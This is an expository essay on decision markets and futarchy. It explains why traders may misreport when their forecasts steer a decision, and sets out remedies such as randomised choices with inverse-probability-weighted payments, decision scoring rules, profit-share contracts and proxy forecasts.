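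Othman and Sandholm considered and rejected two other designs. One puts every combination of action and outcome into a single market, much like Hanson's bets on troops and war, so traders earn money for predicting the choice as well as its result. Suppose the market gives B a 10 per cent chance of going on air. If the last trader can get B on air, she can first raise that chance to nearly 100 per cent and earn about 1 under a base-10 logarithmic score. Doing the same for the favourite, which has a 90 per cent chance, would earn her only about 0.05. She therefore has an incentive to get the less likely option chosen.

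In the other design, people bet on success without specifying an action. This has the same flaw as letting the ordinary share price trigger a chief executive's dismissal. Othman and Sandholm found that people may not trade at all. A trader who knows that a replacement would help would lose money if her sales caused it.

Brown and McCormick spent several months building a market in which groups could reason about a decision and make it. Their paper, *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), cites the manipulation Othman and Sandholm described as an example of why it is hard to base real decisions on such markets.

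### How often traders would lie

The theory assumes that traders think they can influence the final choice. Chen and Kash observe that a trader has no reason to lie if she trusts the market to eventually reach the right forecasts whatever she reports. An ordinary strictly proper score is then enough to encourage honest reports. But a trader who understands the exaggeration example has good reason to doubt that the market will always reach the right forecasts.

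The theory also assumes that traders care only about their average payment. In the solar example, the lie wins 2/3 with probability 2/3 and loses the same amount otherwise, while honesty always earns zero. A cautious trader might refuse that gamble. She could still call wind worthless and correct the solar forecast only partway, which would reduce both her risk and her expected gain but make the company's choice no better.

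Finally, the incentive to steer the choice depends on paying each trader for improving on an earlier forecast, starting with one that the sponsor supplies. Chen and Kash suggest instead offering the full asymmetric score to one randomly selected trader an hour or a day, which would give her the same reason to be honest as a single expert. Offering it to everyone would be costly, because if a hundred traders each gave an honest forecast for a show with an 80 per cent chance, the broadcaster would expect to pay 64, compared with at most 0.64 when they share one score. Hudson shows that the incentive to steer the choice also disappears if two or more equally informed forecasters compete only against each other, with no sponsor's forecast to beat.

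Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether people actually lie. They recruited 398 people online and showed them two urns of 100 balls, each with either 32 or 68 black balls. Each person traded alone in two markets, one for each urn, on whether a ball drawn from it would be black. In one version, a computer drew from the urn with the higher final price. The experimenters had screened out nearly half of applicants with a test of the rules. Lying paid about five times as much as honesty on average.

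The worse urn ended with the higher price 21.8 per cent of the time in this version, compared with 17.4 per cent when the computer drew from both urns and 18.9 per cent when it picked one at random. People did lie, but ordinary mistakes caused most of the wrong choices. In the rounds where lying would pay, the combined error in the two prices was about 6 points higher than when the computer drew from both urns.

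In a second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs. Teschner and colleagues found no sign of manipulation and concluded that a second trader eliminates it, but their data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. In the rounds where lying would pay, the estimated effect on pricing errors was −0.6 points, plus or minus about 10, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the first experiment. When the urns differed, the gap was 36 percentage points, so exaggerating the worse one enough to put it ahead would usually cost far more than in the example with chances of 80 and 75 per cent.

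The participants earned about $2.50 each and had only eight rounds to learn. Traders on the American Civics Exchange, which gave cash prizes for political forecasts, learned a similar trick within a month. The exchange based its prizes on prices at a monthly deadline, and traders moved the prices just before it, too late for anyone to respond. The exchange then switched to an unannounced closing time. A decision market could do the same, but Dynomight's version of the coin market showed that a random close can leave the worse action in the lead if it comes before important news arrives.

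## Choosing at random so that honest forecasts pay

Chen and Kash left open whether any way of choosing at random would give traders in a decision market a reason to be honest. They soon found one, with two co-authors, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. Their method gives every action some chance of being drawn at random and divides each trader's payment by the probability of the action drawn. A forecast about an action with a 10 per cent chance rarely counts, but when it does, the trader wins or loses ten times the usual amount.

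### Dividing the payment by the probability

The decision maker announces that it will draw lots when trading ends. The draw can heavily favour the action with the best forecast, as long as every other action keeps some chance. Write φ(a) for the probability of action a. If the draw picks a and the outcome is w, a trader who changed the forecast for a receives

[S(new forecast for a, w) − S(previous forecast for a, w)] ÷ φ(a).

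She receives nothing for her forecasts about the other actions.

Her expected payment from action a is this amount, averaged over the outcomes and multiplied by φ(a), the chance that the draw picks a. The multiplication and the division cancel, which leaves the expected improvement in the score for a. Her total is therefore

expected payment = sum, over all actions, of the expected improvement in the score for each action.

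She would expect the same total from a set of ordinary prediction markets, one for each action, if she could see how every action turned out. Honesty is the best strategy in each of those markets, so it is also the best strategy here. The probabilities cancel out of the sum, so she gains nothing by changing which action the draw favours.

In the example of the company choosing between solar and wind, the last trader could earn 2/9 by falsely calling wind worthless. Suppose the company now has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the action with the higher forecast and a 10 per cent chance of choosing the other. The trader still knows that solar's chance of a profit is 1/3, not the 2/3 currently forecast, and that the wind forecast of 2/5 is right.

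| Last trader's report | Chance of solar | Expected payment from solar | Expected payment from wind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar 1/3, wind 2/5 (honest) | 10% | 2/9 | 0 | 0.222 |
| Solar 1/3, wind 0 | 90% | 2/9 | −8/25 | −0.098 |

She now expects to earn 2/9 by being honest, because correcting the solar forecast pays even though the company will probably choose wind. Lying still makes solar the favourite, but that no longer helps her, and she expects to lose 8/25 for making the wind forecast less accurate. The division also makes the amounts at stake much larger. If she is honest and the draw picks solar, she wins 6.67 if solar makes a loss and pays 6.67 if it makes a profit, instead of 0.67 in each case.

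In the 2014 paper that introduced the solar example, Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will concentrate on those. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and, when a question with a 10 per cent chance is marked, counting its score ten times.

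Drawing lots does not make honesty the most profitable strategy unless the payments are also divided. Without that division, and with the same 90 and 10 per cent chances, the honest trader would expect 0.1 × 2/9, or 0.022, while the liar would expect 0.9 × 2/9 − 0.1 × 8/25, or 0.168.

A payment rule that makes a single expert honest can fail in a market. Chen and Kash describe a decision maker who picks each of two actions with a probability proportional to its forecast, and a scoring rule that is strictly proper for one expert in that setting. Suppose the market's forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7, and a new trader agrees with both. She earns nothing by leaving them alone, but expects to gain about 0.005 by changing both to 0.75. The change makes the decision maker more likely to pick the worse action, which reduces what the trader has to pay for the previous forecasts. The next trader has no reason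 to change the forecasts back, so the decision maker can no longer tell which action is better.

### Why every action needs a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues also proved the converse. A decision market can be strictly proper only if its decision rule has full support, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability whatever the final forecasts are.

Othman and Sandholm's argument against deterministic rules also applies to rules that randomize among only some of the options. Suppose a company has five possible projects and draws lots among the three with the best forecasts. Two traders who disagree only about one of the other two projects expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment formula can make honesty the best choice for both.

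The requirement is slightly weaker for a single expert. A rule may exclude an action after certain exact forecasts, but arbitrarily close to each of these there must be another forecast after which every action has some chance of being chosen. As Chen and colleagues say, this exception is unlikely to be useful in practice.

The decision maker can choose any probabilities it likes after seeing the final forecasts, then use those probabilities to calculate the payments. Traders do not need to know the probabilities in advance, only to believe that none will be zero.

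Strict properness still makes honesty optimal only for traders who care solely about their payment for the current report. A trader who can come back later may bluff, as in an ordinary prediction market. If traders' information about solar is unrelated to wind, and vice versa, the market behaves like two separate prediction markets, and in theory it will eventually absorb everyone's information even when traders plan ahead. But some information bears on both, such as knowing that electricity prices are about to rise, and Chen and colleagues left this case open in 2014.

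### What the draw costs

Giving a bad action a smaller chance of being chosen reduces the harm from choosing at random but increases the decision maker's maximum possible payment. Suppose the company pays $1,000 times the quadratic score, and both forecasts start at 1/2. Traders then move them to the true values, 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind.

| Chance of taking solar | Company's chance of a profit | Most the company could have had to pay traders |
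|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.67% | $1,000 |
| 10% | 39.33% | $5,000 |
| 1% | 39.93% | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 39.99% | $500,000 |

The company expects to pay the traders about $76 in every row. The last column is the amount it would have to set aside before trading, in case traders forecast that solar was certain to fail, the draw picked solar, and solar did fail. The company would then owe them the full amount on top of its losses from solar.

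As the smallest probability approaches zero, the possible loss grows without limit. Chen, Kash and colleagues therefore suggest starting from a budget. For each action, the decision maker takes the largest payment that the final forecasts could require, before dividing by the action's probability, and divides it by the budget. The result is the smallest probability the action can have if the payment is to stay within the budget. In the example, the largest payments are $278 for solar and $180 for wind. With a budget of $10,000, solar needs a probability of at least 2.8 per cent and wind at least 1.8 per cent. The company gives solar its minimum and wind the remaining 97.2 per cent. If the budget were below about $458, the minimum probabilities would add up to more than 1, and the company could not run the market.

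Traders also face larger losses when the the company is less likely to choose an option. If it chooses solar with a 10 per cent chance, the honest trader who lowers solar's forecast from 2/3 to 1/3 has a 3.3 per cent chance of owing $6,667. If it chooses solar with a 1 per cent chance, she has a 0.33 per cent chance of owing $66,667. The theory assumes that she cares only about her average payment, which is the same in both cases. Many people would refuse the second bet, and the company would need some assurance that those who accepted it could pay.

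### Contracts that limit traders' losses

Wang and Pfeiffer designed a version in which traders buy contracts and can lose only what they paid. An ordinary contract on solar making a loss would pay $1. Theirs pays $1 divided by the probability that the company chooses solar. At a probability of 10 per cent, it pays $10 if the company chooses solar and makes a loss. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the buyer gets no refund if the company chooses wind.

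The trader who thinks solar has a 2/3 chance of making a loss values this contract at 0.1 × 2/3 × $10, or 67 cents. If it costs 33 cents, she expects to double her money and can lose at most 33 cents. A program sets the prices with a formula derived from a scoring rule, so her expected profit is the same as under that rule.

Contracts without refunds also give traders more reason to research unlikely actions. With refunds, a trader who finds a $5 bargain on an action with a 10 per cent chance of being chosen expects to gain only 50 cents. Under Wang and Pfeiffer's design she expects to gain the full $5, because the contract pays more when the action is less likely. If the decision is a year away and the interest rate is 4 per cent, she gains by correcting any mispricing above 4 per cent, whereas with refunds the mispricing would have to exceed 40 per cent.

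The sponsor takes on the risk that the traders no longer bear. In an example of Wang and Pfeiffer's, a trader uses the logarithmic rule to raise one outcome of action A from 50 to 88 per cent and one outcome of action B from 50 to 73 per cent. If A has a 10 per cent chance and B a 90 per cent chance, their formulas give these limits:

| | Most the trader can lose | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|
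| Scoring rule | $14.34 | $5.66 |
| Contracts | $2.05 | $17.95 |

The sponsor's possible loss also depends on how many contracts people buy, so no advance deposit is certain to cover it. Someone could spend $1,000 on a bundle containing equal numbers of contracts on "solar makes a profit" and "solar makes a loss". The purchase wouldn't change the forecasts, but the bundle would pay $10,000 if the draw picked solar. The bundle's price equals its expected payout, and the sponsor has to sell as many bundles as people want.

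Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that insurers take the sponsor's side of these lotteries. An insurer would receive $1,000 for each such bundle and pay out $10,000 if the draw picks solar, which has a 10 per cent chance. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to Dynomight about a related scheme that counts bets only after a random choice, suggests that a sponsor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to provide $10 million might pay an insurer about $10,010. One reader suggested running 1,000 markets at once and counting exactly one, so that the sponsor would know the total in advance. These ideas make the sponsor's costs more predictable, but traders still face long odds, and another reader expected them to want considerably more than a thousandfold increase in the payout.

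Wang and Pfeiffer propose contracts partly because most traders know them better than scoring rules. But a buyer does not know what a contract will pay, because the probabilities depend on the final forecasts. Chen, Kash and colleagues had already listed variable payouts among the undesirable features of any such contract.

### Keeping a promise to choose badly

Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who must hire one of two developers. Developer A has a 70 per cent chance of finishing a project on time, and developer B has an 80 per cent chance. Strict properness requires the manager to hire A with some probability. But once the forecasts are in, the manager knows what the traders know, so hiring A would only make a delay more likely. The manager would also have to pay out on the forecasts about A, which have the largest multiplier.

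If traders expect the manager to ignore the draw and hire B anyway, they have no reason to be accurate about A. Chen, Kash and colleagues concede that the manager's promise to follow the draw is not credible and think a practical decision market will probably need a more credible design.

The manager could ask an outsider to conduct the draw in public, and could sign a contract to accept the result. A manager who makes many such decisions might also earn the traders' trust, but this would take a long time if the probabilities are small. If the less promising candidate has a 1 per cent chance each time, an honest manager has a 37 per cent chance of making a hundred decisions without hiring any of the less promising candidates. Traders could not easily distinguish that manager from one who always ignores the draw.

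A promise to follow the random draw is easiest to believe when mistakes do little harm and the decision maker would like to experiment anyway, such as when a firm is choosing between advertisements. When an action could ruin the decision maker, the promise is hardest to believe. Removing that action from the list solves this problem, but then nobody can earn anything by showing that the action is safe.

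Hanson's milder scheme randomly rejects 5 per cent of the proposals that the market accepts. It is easier to follow because it never forces a decision maker to adopt something the traders dislike. However, it does not have full support, because a proposal that the market rejects has no chance of being adopted, so nobody can test the forecast that it would do harm.

### Whether the weights also remove decision selection bias

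Statisticians use the same division, called inverse-probability weighting, to estimate the effect of an action from cases in which people chose it for their own reasons. They weight each case by 1/p, where p is the probability that someone in those circumstances would choose the action.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms like the one in the chief executive example, 500 are in a good state and 500 are in a bad one. Boards dismiss the chief executive in 10 per cent of the good firms and 80 per cent of the bad ones.

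| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that dismiss | 50 | 400 |
| Weight for each firm | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 |
| Firms after weighting | 500 | 500 |
| Value after a dismissal | 125 | 85 |

Without weights, the average value after a dismissal is 89.4, because most of these firms were already in trouble. With weights, it is 105, which is what the average would be if someone had imposed the dismissal. The same calculation for firms that keep their chief executive gives 100, so the true effect of a dismissal is 5.

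A market with weighted payments would reach the same prices if the board really chose by lot with these probabilities and divided each payment by the probability of the action chosen. But the probabilities must reflect everything that influenced the choice. Boards dismiss in 45 per cent of cases overall, but dividing every payment by 0.45 would give every dismissal the same weight and leave the price at 89.4. Each action must also have some chance of being chosen in each state. If boards always dismissed in the bad state, no weighting could show what a bad firm would be worth under its old chief executive.

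The weights therefore do not help in an advisory market whose decision maker acts on private information and cannot or will not say how likely each choice was, but they do help when the final forecasts determine those probabilities. Hanson attributes decision selection bias to information that arrives between the trades and the decision. If that information can affect the decision only by changing the final forecasts, the probabilities used in the draw already reflect it.

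The two coins in Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* show this. Coin A has a 60 per cent chance of heads, coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads, and in the market that Bolton Bailey ran, an announcement revealed coin B's nature before the close. Suppose the leading coin has a 90 per cent chance in the final draw and the other has 10 per cent. With refunds and no weights, a contract on coin B would be worth about 93 cents before the announcement, because most of the bets that count would be on a coin that always lands heads. With weights, its value is

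0.59 × 0.9 × ($1 ÷ 0.9) + 0.41 × 0.1 × $0 = $0.59.

Coin B is now worth 59 cents and coin A 60 cents, so the early prices rank the coins correctly. However, the draw lowers the chance of heads from 83.6 per cent to 78.8 per cent, because the decision maker sometimes flips the worse coin even after everyone knows which coin is worse.

Dynomight's theorem that no payment formula makes traders bid their true estimates assumes that the market refunds every bet when the closing price is below a cut-off. With full support, some bets count whatever the closing price, so the theorem does not apply. If the market also weights the payments, the theorem's two traders, who estimate 40 and 55 per cent, should bid 40 and 55 cents.

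### Random decisions without weights

Many proposals to fix futarchy make some decisions at random without changing the payments. Rasmont argues that this barely helps, as the bronze bull example shows. The market approves the bull with probability 0.7 in good times and 0.3 in bad, so the conditional prices favour it by 0.15 even though it lowers welfare by 0.05.

Suppose a coin flip replaces the market's choice in a share ε of cases. The chance of approval in good times becomes 0.7(1 − ε) + 0.5ε, which is 0.69 when ε is 5 per cent. In bad times it becomes 0.31. The difference between the two prices is then

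0.2(1 − ε) − 0.05.

With 5 per cent of decisions made at random, the difference falls only from 0.15 to 0.14. The prices favour the bull until ε reaches 75 per cent, when coin flips replace about three-quarters of the market's choices and the two prices are equal. The prices would show the bull's full harm only if every decision were random.

Deciding 5 per cent of cases by coin flip is enough if the market also weights the payments. Suppose the 0.7 and 0.3 arise because the market approves the bull only after a favourable public report on the economy. With the coin flips, the chance of approval is 97.5 per cent after a favourable report and 2.5 per cent after an unfavourable one. Dividing the payments for approvals by these chances gives approvals after each kind of report their proper weight. Even before the report, the price is then 0.70 for approval and 0.75 for rejection, and these prices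 correctly show that the bull would do harm.

Rasmont's calculation is therefore a good argument against adding a few coin flips to an ordinary futarchy, but it does not apply to weighted payments. The weakness of weighted payments is that they rely on rare events. After an unfavourable report, a bet on approval counts only one time in 40, at 40 times the usual stakes, and even then the government must be willing to build a bull that its market has just rejected.

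## Paying for a recommendation or for a proxy forecast

A company that cannot credibly promise to choose at random can ask its expert only which investment is better. It could always follow her advice and pay her 1 per cent of the profit. If she expects a profit of $3 million from solar and $4 million from wind, she expects to earn $30,000 by recommending solar and $40,000 by recommending wind, so she recommends wind.

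The company learns nothing reliable about probabilities from this arrangement, because the expert earns the same whatever she says about the chance of a loss. The arrangement also requires her to share the losses. Suppose a third project is equally likely to make $10 million or lose $8 million, for an average profit of $1 million. If she didn't have to pay when the company lost money, she would expect $50,000 from this project and would recommend it over wind.

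### Which aims an expert can share

Paying the expert a share of the profit suits a company that wants the highest average profit. Chen and colleagues worked out which other aims a payment can give an expert. They describe a decision maker by how it ranks probability distributions over outcomes, such as "a 2/3 chance of a profit and a 1/3 chance of a loss". Apart from a technical condition, some payment rule always leads the expert to recommend the decision maker's favourite action if and only if some convex function has higher values for the distributions the decision maker prefers. A function is convex if its value for a mixture of two distributions is never more than the weighted average of its values for the two.

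The condition arises because the highest payments the expert can expect form a convex curve when plotted against the true probabilities, as in the example of the two shows. She therefore ranks the actions by a convex function, and her ranking can match the decision maker's only if the decision maker's also follows one. Conversely, if G is a suitable convex function, the decision maker can pay her according to the tangent to G at the distribution she reports. An honest expert then expects to earn exactly G of the true distribution, so she recommends the action for which G is highest.

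Average profit passes the test because linear functions are convex. Average profit minus the variance of profit also passes, and might suit a cautious company. The preference of a council with one grant and two deserving villages may fail. If the council prefers a fair draw to giving the grant directly to either village, it ranks a mixture above both of its parts, which no convex function can do. An expert who serves a convex preference therefore never needs to recommend a lottery between actions, because the best single action is at least as good.

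If the function is strictly convex, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions is always worth less than the weighted average of their values, the expert also has a strict incentive to report the whole distribution honestly for the action she recommends. A company that cares only about success or failure can rank actions by p², where p is the chance of success, because p² is strictly convex and gives the same order as p. When three or more profits are possible, no strictly convex function gives the same order as average profit, so a company that cares about average profit can't use this method.

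### What a decision scoring rule can reveal

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied an expert who recommends an action and forecasts the outcome of that action only. The decision maker takes the action, observes the outcome and pays the expert. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the decision maker values it, which for a company could be profit. They proved that if the payment makes honest recommendations optimal, it can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest only about the outcome's expected utility. It cannot do the same for the variance of the profit or the chance of a loss, except in marginal cases such as punishing her when something happens that she had called impossible.

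The quadratic score can lead an expert to recommend a worse option because its outcome is easier to predict. Suppose wind would make $1 million, $2 million, $3 million or $4 million with equal chances, while solar would make exactly $1 million. An honest forecast scores 1 for solar and only 1/4 for wind, so the expert recommends solar.

Adding a smaller score to a share of the profit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the company pays the expert 1 per cent of the profit plus $1,000 times the quadratic score. She would earn $25,250 on average by recommending wind, which has an average profit of $2.5 million. If solar were certain to make $2.45 million, she would earn $25,500 by recommending it, gaining $250 but costing the company $50,000 on average. She would still recommend solar only if its profit was above $2.425 million, so her advice could not cost the company more than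 $75,000 on average in this example. A company that badly wants to know its chance of a loss might accept that.

The proof begins with two actions that have the same expected utility. If the expert expected to earn more by recommending the more predictable one, she would still recommend it when it was very slightly worse. An honest expert must therefore expect the same payment from both. Now suppose she forecasts a wide spread of profits when the true spread is narrow, with the same average. The wide distribution is a mixture of the true one and some third distribution, also with that average. With the wide forecast, she cannot expect more than the honest payment under either part of the mixture, but she expects exactly that payment under the mixture itself. She must therefore expect the honest payment under each part, including the true distribution, so she loses nothing by making the false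 forecast.

Similar reasoning fixes how the payment depends on the result. For any given report, it must be an affine function of the realised utility, which means a fixed sum plus a constant multiple of the utility. The multiple cannot be negative, or the expert would recommend the worst action. If m is the expected utility she reports and y is the utility the decision maker actually gets, every such rule has the form

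payment = F(m) + f(m) × (y − m),

where F is a convex function that never falls as m rises, and f(m) is its slope at m. If the true expected utility is μ, her expected payment is the height at μ of the tangent to F at m. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so she does best by reporting m = μ, which earns her F(μ). If F is strictly convex and always rising, any other report costs her money, and so does recommending a worse action.

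If F is a straight line, the rule pays a plain share of the profit. Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule uses F(m) = m², with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The slope is 2m, so the payment is m² + 2m(y − m) = 2my − m². As before, this is 1 − (1 − m)² after a success and −m² after a failure. The formula is dangerous if expected utility can be negative, because m² is higher for an expected loss of $5 million than for an expected profit of $4 million.

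Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret all these rules as ways of selling the expert shares in the project at a rising price. Suppose a share pays $1,000 for every $1 million of profit, and the price starts at zero and rises smoothly by $500 with each share she buys. If she recommends wind and expects a profit of $4 million, a share is worth $4,000 to her, so she stops at eight shares. She pays $16,000 for shares she expects to pay $32,000, so her expected gain is $16,000. If she recommended solar, with its expected profit of $3 million, she would stop at six shares and expect to gain only $9,000. The company can infer her profit estimate from the number of shares she buys.

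Their rules also cover a decision maker with private information. A board that knows whether its firm is in a good or bad state can ask for a separate recommendation for each state, and sell shares that pay only if the board saw that state. The board must disclose afterwards which state it saw. In the chief executive example, the expert would recommend dismissal in both states, and the board's private knowledge would not distort her answer.

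### Several experts

With several experts, the decision maker can pay each of them by such a rule, taking the others' reports into account. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved a converse: if an expert's information could still support any conclusion given the others' reports, her payment has to be a proper decision scoring rule. This requirement creates two problems for anyone who wants something like a market.

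Experts must not profit when the project does badly, so they cannot bet against it. Their payment also cannot depend on how much they change the decision maker's mind. Suppose everyone expects $4 million from wind and $1 million from solar. One expert confirms these figures, while another finds that they are reversed. Both experts now expect $4 million from the best action, so both must expect the same payment, even though only the second has saved the decision maker $3 million. A prediction market would pay the first expert nothing. The decision maker can avoid this restriction only by setting each expert's pay in advance, based on how useful that expert's kind of information is likely to be.

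The restriction is looser when one expert cannot affect the choice. If the company will follow the first expert's recommendation whatever the second says, it can pay the second by the quadratic score to forecast the result. The company then gets honest probabilities for the chosen action, but it ignores anything the second expert knows about which action is best.

### Experts who must pay to learn

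A tiny share of the profit is enough to make the expert honest if she already has her information, but the size of the share matters if she has to do research first. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a company that doesn't know what its experts could find out or what the research would cost them. They measure a contract by its regret, the difference between what the company ends up with and what it could have had by controlling the research itself and paying only the cost.

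Suppose the right research would raise the expected profit by $1 million. If a single expert gets 10 per cent of the increase, she won't do research that costs her slightly more than $100,000, and the company misses a net gain of nearly $900,000. If she gets 90 per cent and the research is free, the company gives her $900,000 more than it needed to. A half share limits either loss, called the regret, to $500,000. With n experts, giving each of them 1/(n + 1) of the profit limits the regret to n/(n + 1) of the value of the research. No other contract does as well in the worst case, including those that also reward forecasts.

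With three experts, this means giving away three-quarters of the profit. The guarantee also assumes that the experts settle on the equilibrium that is best for the company. If each expert's research is useless without the others', they might all do nothing instead.

Knowing more about the experts improves the guarantee, though the best contract may then pay identical experts differently. If two experts can do the same research at the same cost, and incomplete research is worthless, the best contract gives one a 40 per cent share and the other 20 per cent. The regret is then at most 60 per cent of the value of the research, compared with 67 per cent for equal shares. The larger share is enough to pay for expensive research that needs only one expert, and the smaller share is enough for the second expert when the research needs both but is cheaper.

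These figures are for a company that knows almost nothing about what the research costs the expert, and most companies know more. If the research is worth $1 million and cannot cost the expert more than $50,000, a share just above 5 per cent is enough to make it worthwhile for the expert.

A fixed share has another advantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that every other rule that rewards good recommendations sometimes makes an expert prefer research that is irrelevant to the decision over research that is relevant. Suppose wind will make $2 million or $6 million, depending on the economy, and solar will always make $1 million less than wind. Learning about the economy can't change the choice. But under the rising share price, the expert expects to gain $16,000 if she doesn't know the state of the economy and $20,000 if she does, so she would spend up to $4,000 to find out. With a fixed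 share, she would spend nothing.

### Forecasting something else

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest asking for forecasts of a proxy that is related to the outcome and that the decision maker will observe whichever action it chooses.

In the main version, a company is choosing between two products and has its own private evidence about one of them, such as a test result. Experts forecast the result in turn under a market scoring rule. The company then reveals the result, pays the experts and launches whichever product looks better. No expert can affect her payment by influencing the choice, so the company never has to launch the product that looks worse.

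Suppose each product has an even chance of success. A product that would succeed passes a test with probability 2/3, and one that would fail passes with probability 1/3. Each expert has run a similar test of her own. The first expert's test of product 1 was a pass, so she thinks it has a 2/3 chance of success. Her forecast that it will pass the company's test should be

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

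(Wang and Pfeiffer use 0.67 in their version of this example, but that is the chance that the product succeeds.) Product 2 also passed the second expert's test, so she forecasts 5/9 for it. The company knows how reliable the tests are and can work back from 5/9 to a 2/3 chance of success for each product. Product 1 failed the company's one test, which lowers that product's chance of success to 1/2, so the company launches product 2.

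The company must be able to verify the proxy, and the proxy must be related to success. Let a be the chance that a good product passes the test and b the chance that a bad one does. An expert who thinks the chance of success is q should forecast b + (a − b)q. In theory, any difference between a and b is enough to give her an incentive to report honestly. But the expected reward for correcting a forecast is proportional to the square of that difference. If the company pays $1,000 times the quadratic score, an expert who moves a forecast of success from 1/2 to 2/3 expects to earn about $56 when everyone will see the outcome. She expects to earn about $6 if she forecasts the test instead. If good products passed the test 55 per cent of the time and bad ones 45 per cent, she would expect to earn about 56 cents, too little to pay for much research.

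Each product also needs some chance of being the one the company has tested. If the experts know that the company tested product 1, they have no reason to be accurate about product 2. This resembles full-support randomisation, but choosing at random which product to test is much cheaper than choosing at random which one to launch.

A more serious limit is that experts earn money only for information that helps predict the proxy. Wang and Pfeiffer assume that a product's success or failure is the only link between the experts' evidence and the company's. If the proxy is a laboratory test of reliability, an expert who knows that a competitor is about to launch a cheaper product has no reason to mention it. If she knows the laboratory is too lenient, she will raise her forecast, and the company may mistake this for good news about the product. A useful proxy must therefore reflect nearly everything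 that matters for the decision.

A company without evidence of its own can get a proxy by giving an adviser a share of the profit in return for her evidence. The other experts forecast what she will report. The company could also avoid waiting for the product's results by asking two people for their evidence and paying them when they agree. It would use their answers to earlier questions to penalise agreement that comes from always saying the same thing. Both methods fail if the people supplying the proxy collude with those forecasting it.

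Wang and Pfeiffer tested the main version in a simulation with three learning programs as the experts. After about 5 million rounds, the decisions were as good as those of a statistical model that could see all the evidence. This confirms that simple programs can learn to play the game honestly, but the simulated evidence had the structure the theory assumes.

### What each method costs

| Method | What the payment makes people honest about | Main cost to the decision maker |
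|---|---|---|
| Forecasts with full-support randomisation | The outcome of every action | Sometimes taking a bad action, and a risk of very large payments |
| Share of the result | Which action is best | Part of the profit, for every expert |
| Decision scoring rule with a strictly convex F | Which action is best and its expected utility | Part of the profit, and some reward for irrelevant research |
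| Proxy forecasts | The proxy | Obtaining a good proxy, and higher stakes if it is weak |

For a company with one expert and a profit it can measure, giving the expert a share of the profit seems hard to beat, and selling the shares at a rising price also produces an estimate of the profit at little extra cost. Shares are a poor way to collect small pieces of information from a hundred people, because they pay those who add nothing. Proxy forecasts work better with a crowd, but good proxies may be rare for the decisions where advice is most valuable, such as whether to replace a chief executive or adopt an untried policy. Without a good proxy, a decision maker who wants many people's honest forecasts for actions it will probably reject still has to take those actions occasionally.

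## Traders who profit from the decision itself

A builder who hopes to win a council's contract may also trade in the market that helps choose the winner. If the contract would bring her $1 million in profit, she still comes out ahead if she loses less than that on bets that get her the work. This motive is separate from an expert's temptation to lie for a better score, and it can be much stronger.

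### How a manipulator can attract informed traders

Hanson's usual reply is that a manipulator gives money away to anyone who knows the true chance of the event. Suppose an ordinary prediction market trades a contract that pays $1 if a bridge opens on time. The true chance is 50 per cent, but the bridge's builder keeps buying at 60 cents because she wants a high price to reassure investors. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell to her and make 10 cents a contract on average. The chance of this profit also gives other people a reason to find out how construction is going.

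*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adapts a trading model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's simplest version, one informed trader hides among people who buy and sell at random. If the random trading doubles, the informed trader can trade twice as much without making her trades easier to detect, so her profit doubles and the price stays just as accurate.

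Hanson and Oprea modeled a market with a manipulator who wants the price to be near a private target. Other traders allow for the target they expect her to have, so her average target has no effect on prices. The part of her target that they can't predict acts like random trading. It makes information more profitable, so traders acquire more of it, and prices can become more accurate on average than they would be without her.

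The argument assumes that other traders suspect a manipulator, have enough money to oppose her, and earn something by being right. The last assumption is weaker in conditional markets.

### What refunds change

Suppose the council must hire one of two builders, Alder or Birch. Alder has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time and Birch 70 per cent. The council will hire whichever has the higher conditional price. Birch's owner buys contracts on her own firm until they cost 81 cents.

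A trader who knows the true chances can sell Birch's owner a contract worth 70 cents and expect to make 11 cents if the council hires Birch. But if enough people sell, Birch's price falls below Alder's, the council hires Alder, and the sellers get a refund. So they profit only if the council still hires Birch. Birch's owner loses money on her trades only if Birch is hired, so she loses almost nothing if her attempt fails.

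A seller either makes 11 cents or gets her stake back, but she loses interest while her money is tied up. The lost interest can outweigh her expected gain, especially if Birch is unlikely to be hired. The more confident traders are that somebody else will stop Birch, the less reason each of them has to help.

The forum question *Manipulation resistance of futarchy* asks why other speculators could stop a trader who would gain a large private benefit from the decision. If she gains b from the decision and has to buy n contracts worth v each to secure it, she can pay up to v + b/n per contract without losing money overall.

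*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives an example. Someone proposes that a crypto organisation pay their consulting company $1 million for work it doesn't need. The organisation's token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed, and the proposal passes if the "if passed" price is $1.02. The proposer can buy tokens at that price, overpaying by 4 cents each, and would have to buy 25 million to lose the full $1 million. If other traders sell only 10 million, the proposer loses $400,000 on the tokens and gains $600,000 overall.

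Those other traders may be hard to find. If only people who already own the token can sell it, many may prefer to keep a slightly damaged investment. Letting outsiders sell tokens they don't own would bring in more money, though these sellers would lose if the proposal turned out to be better than they thought. Manipulation can therefore fail even with refunds, but the result depends on how much money each side will risk as well as on who is right.

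### Pork, Inc. and the 1 per cent draw

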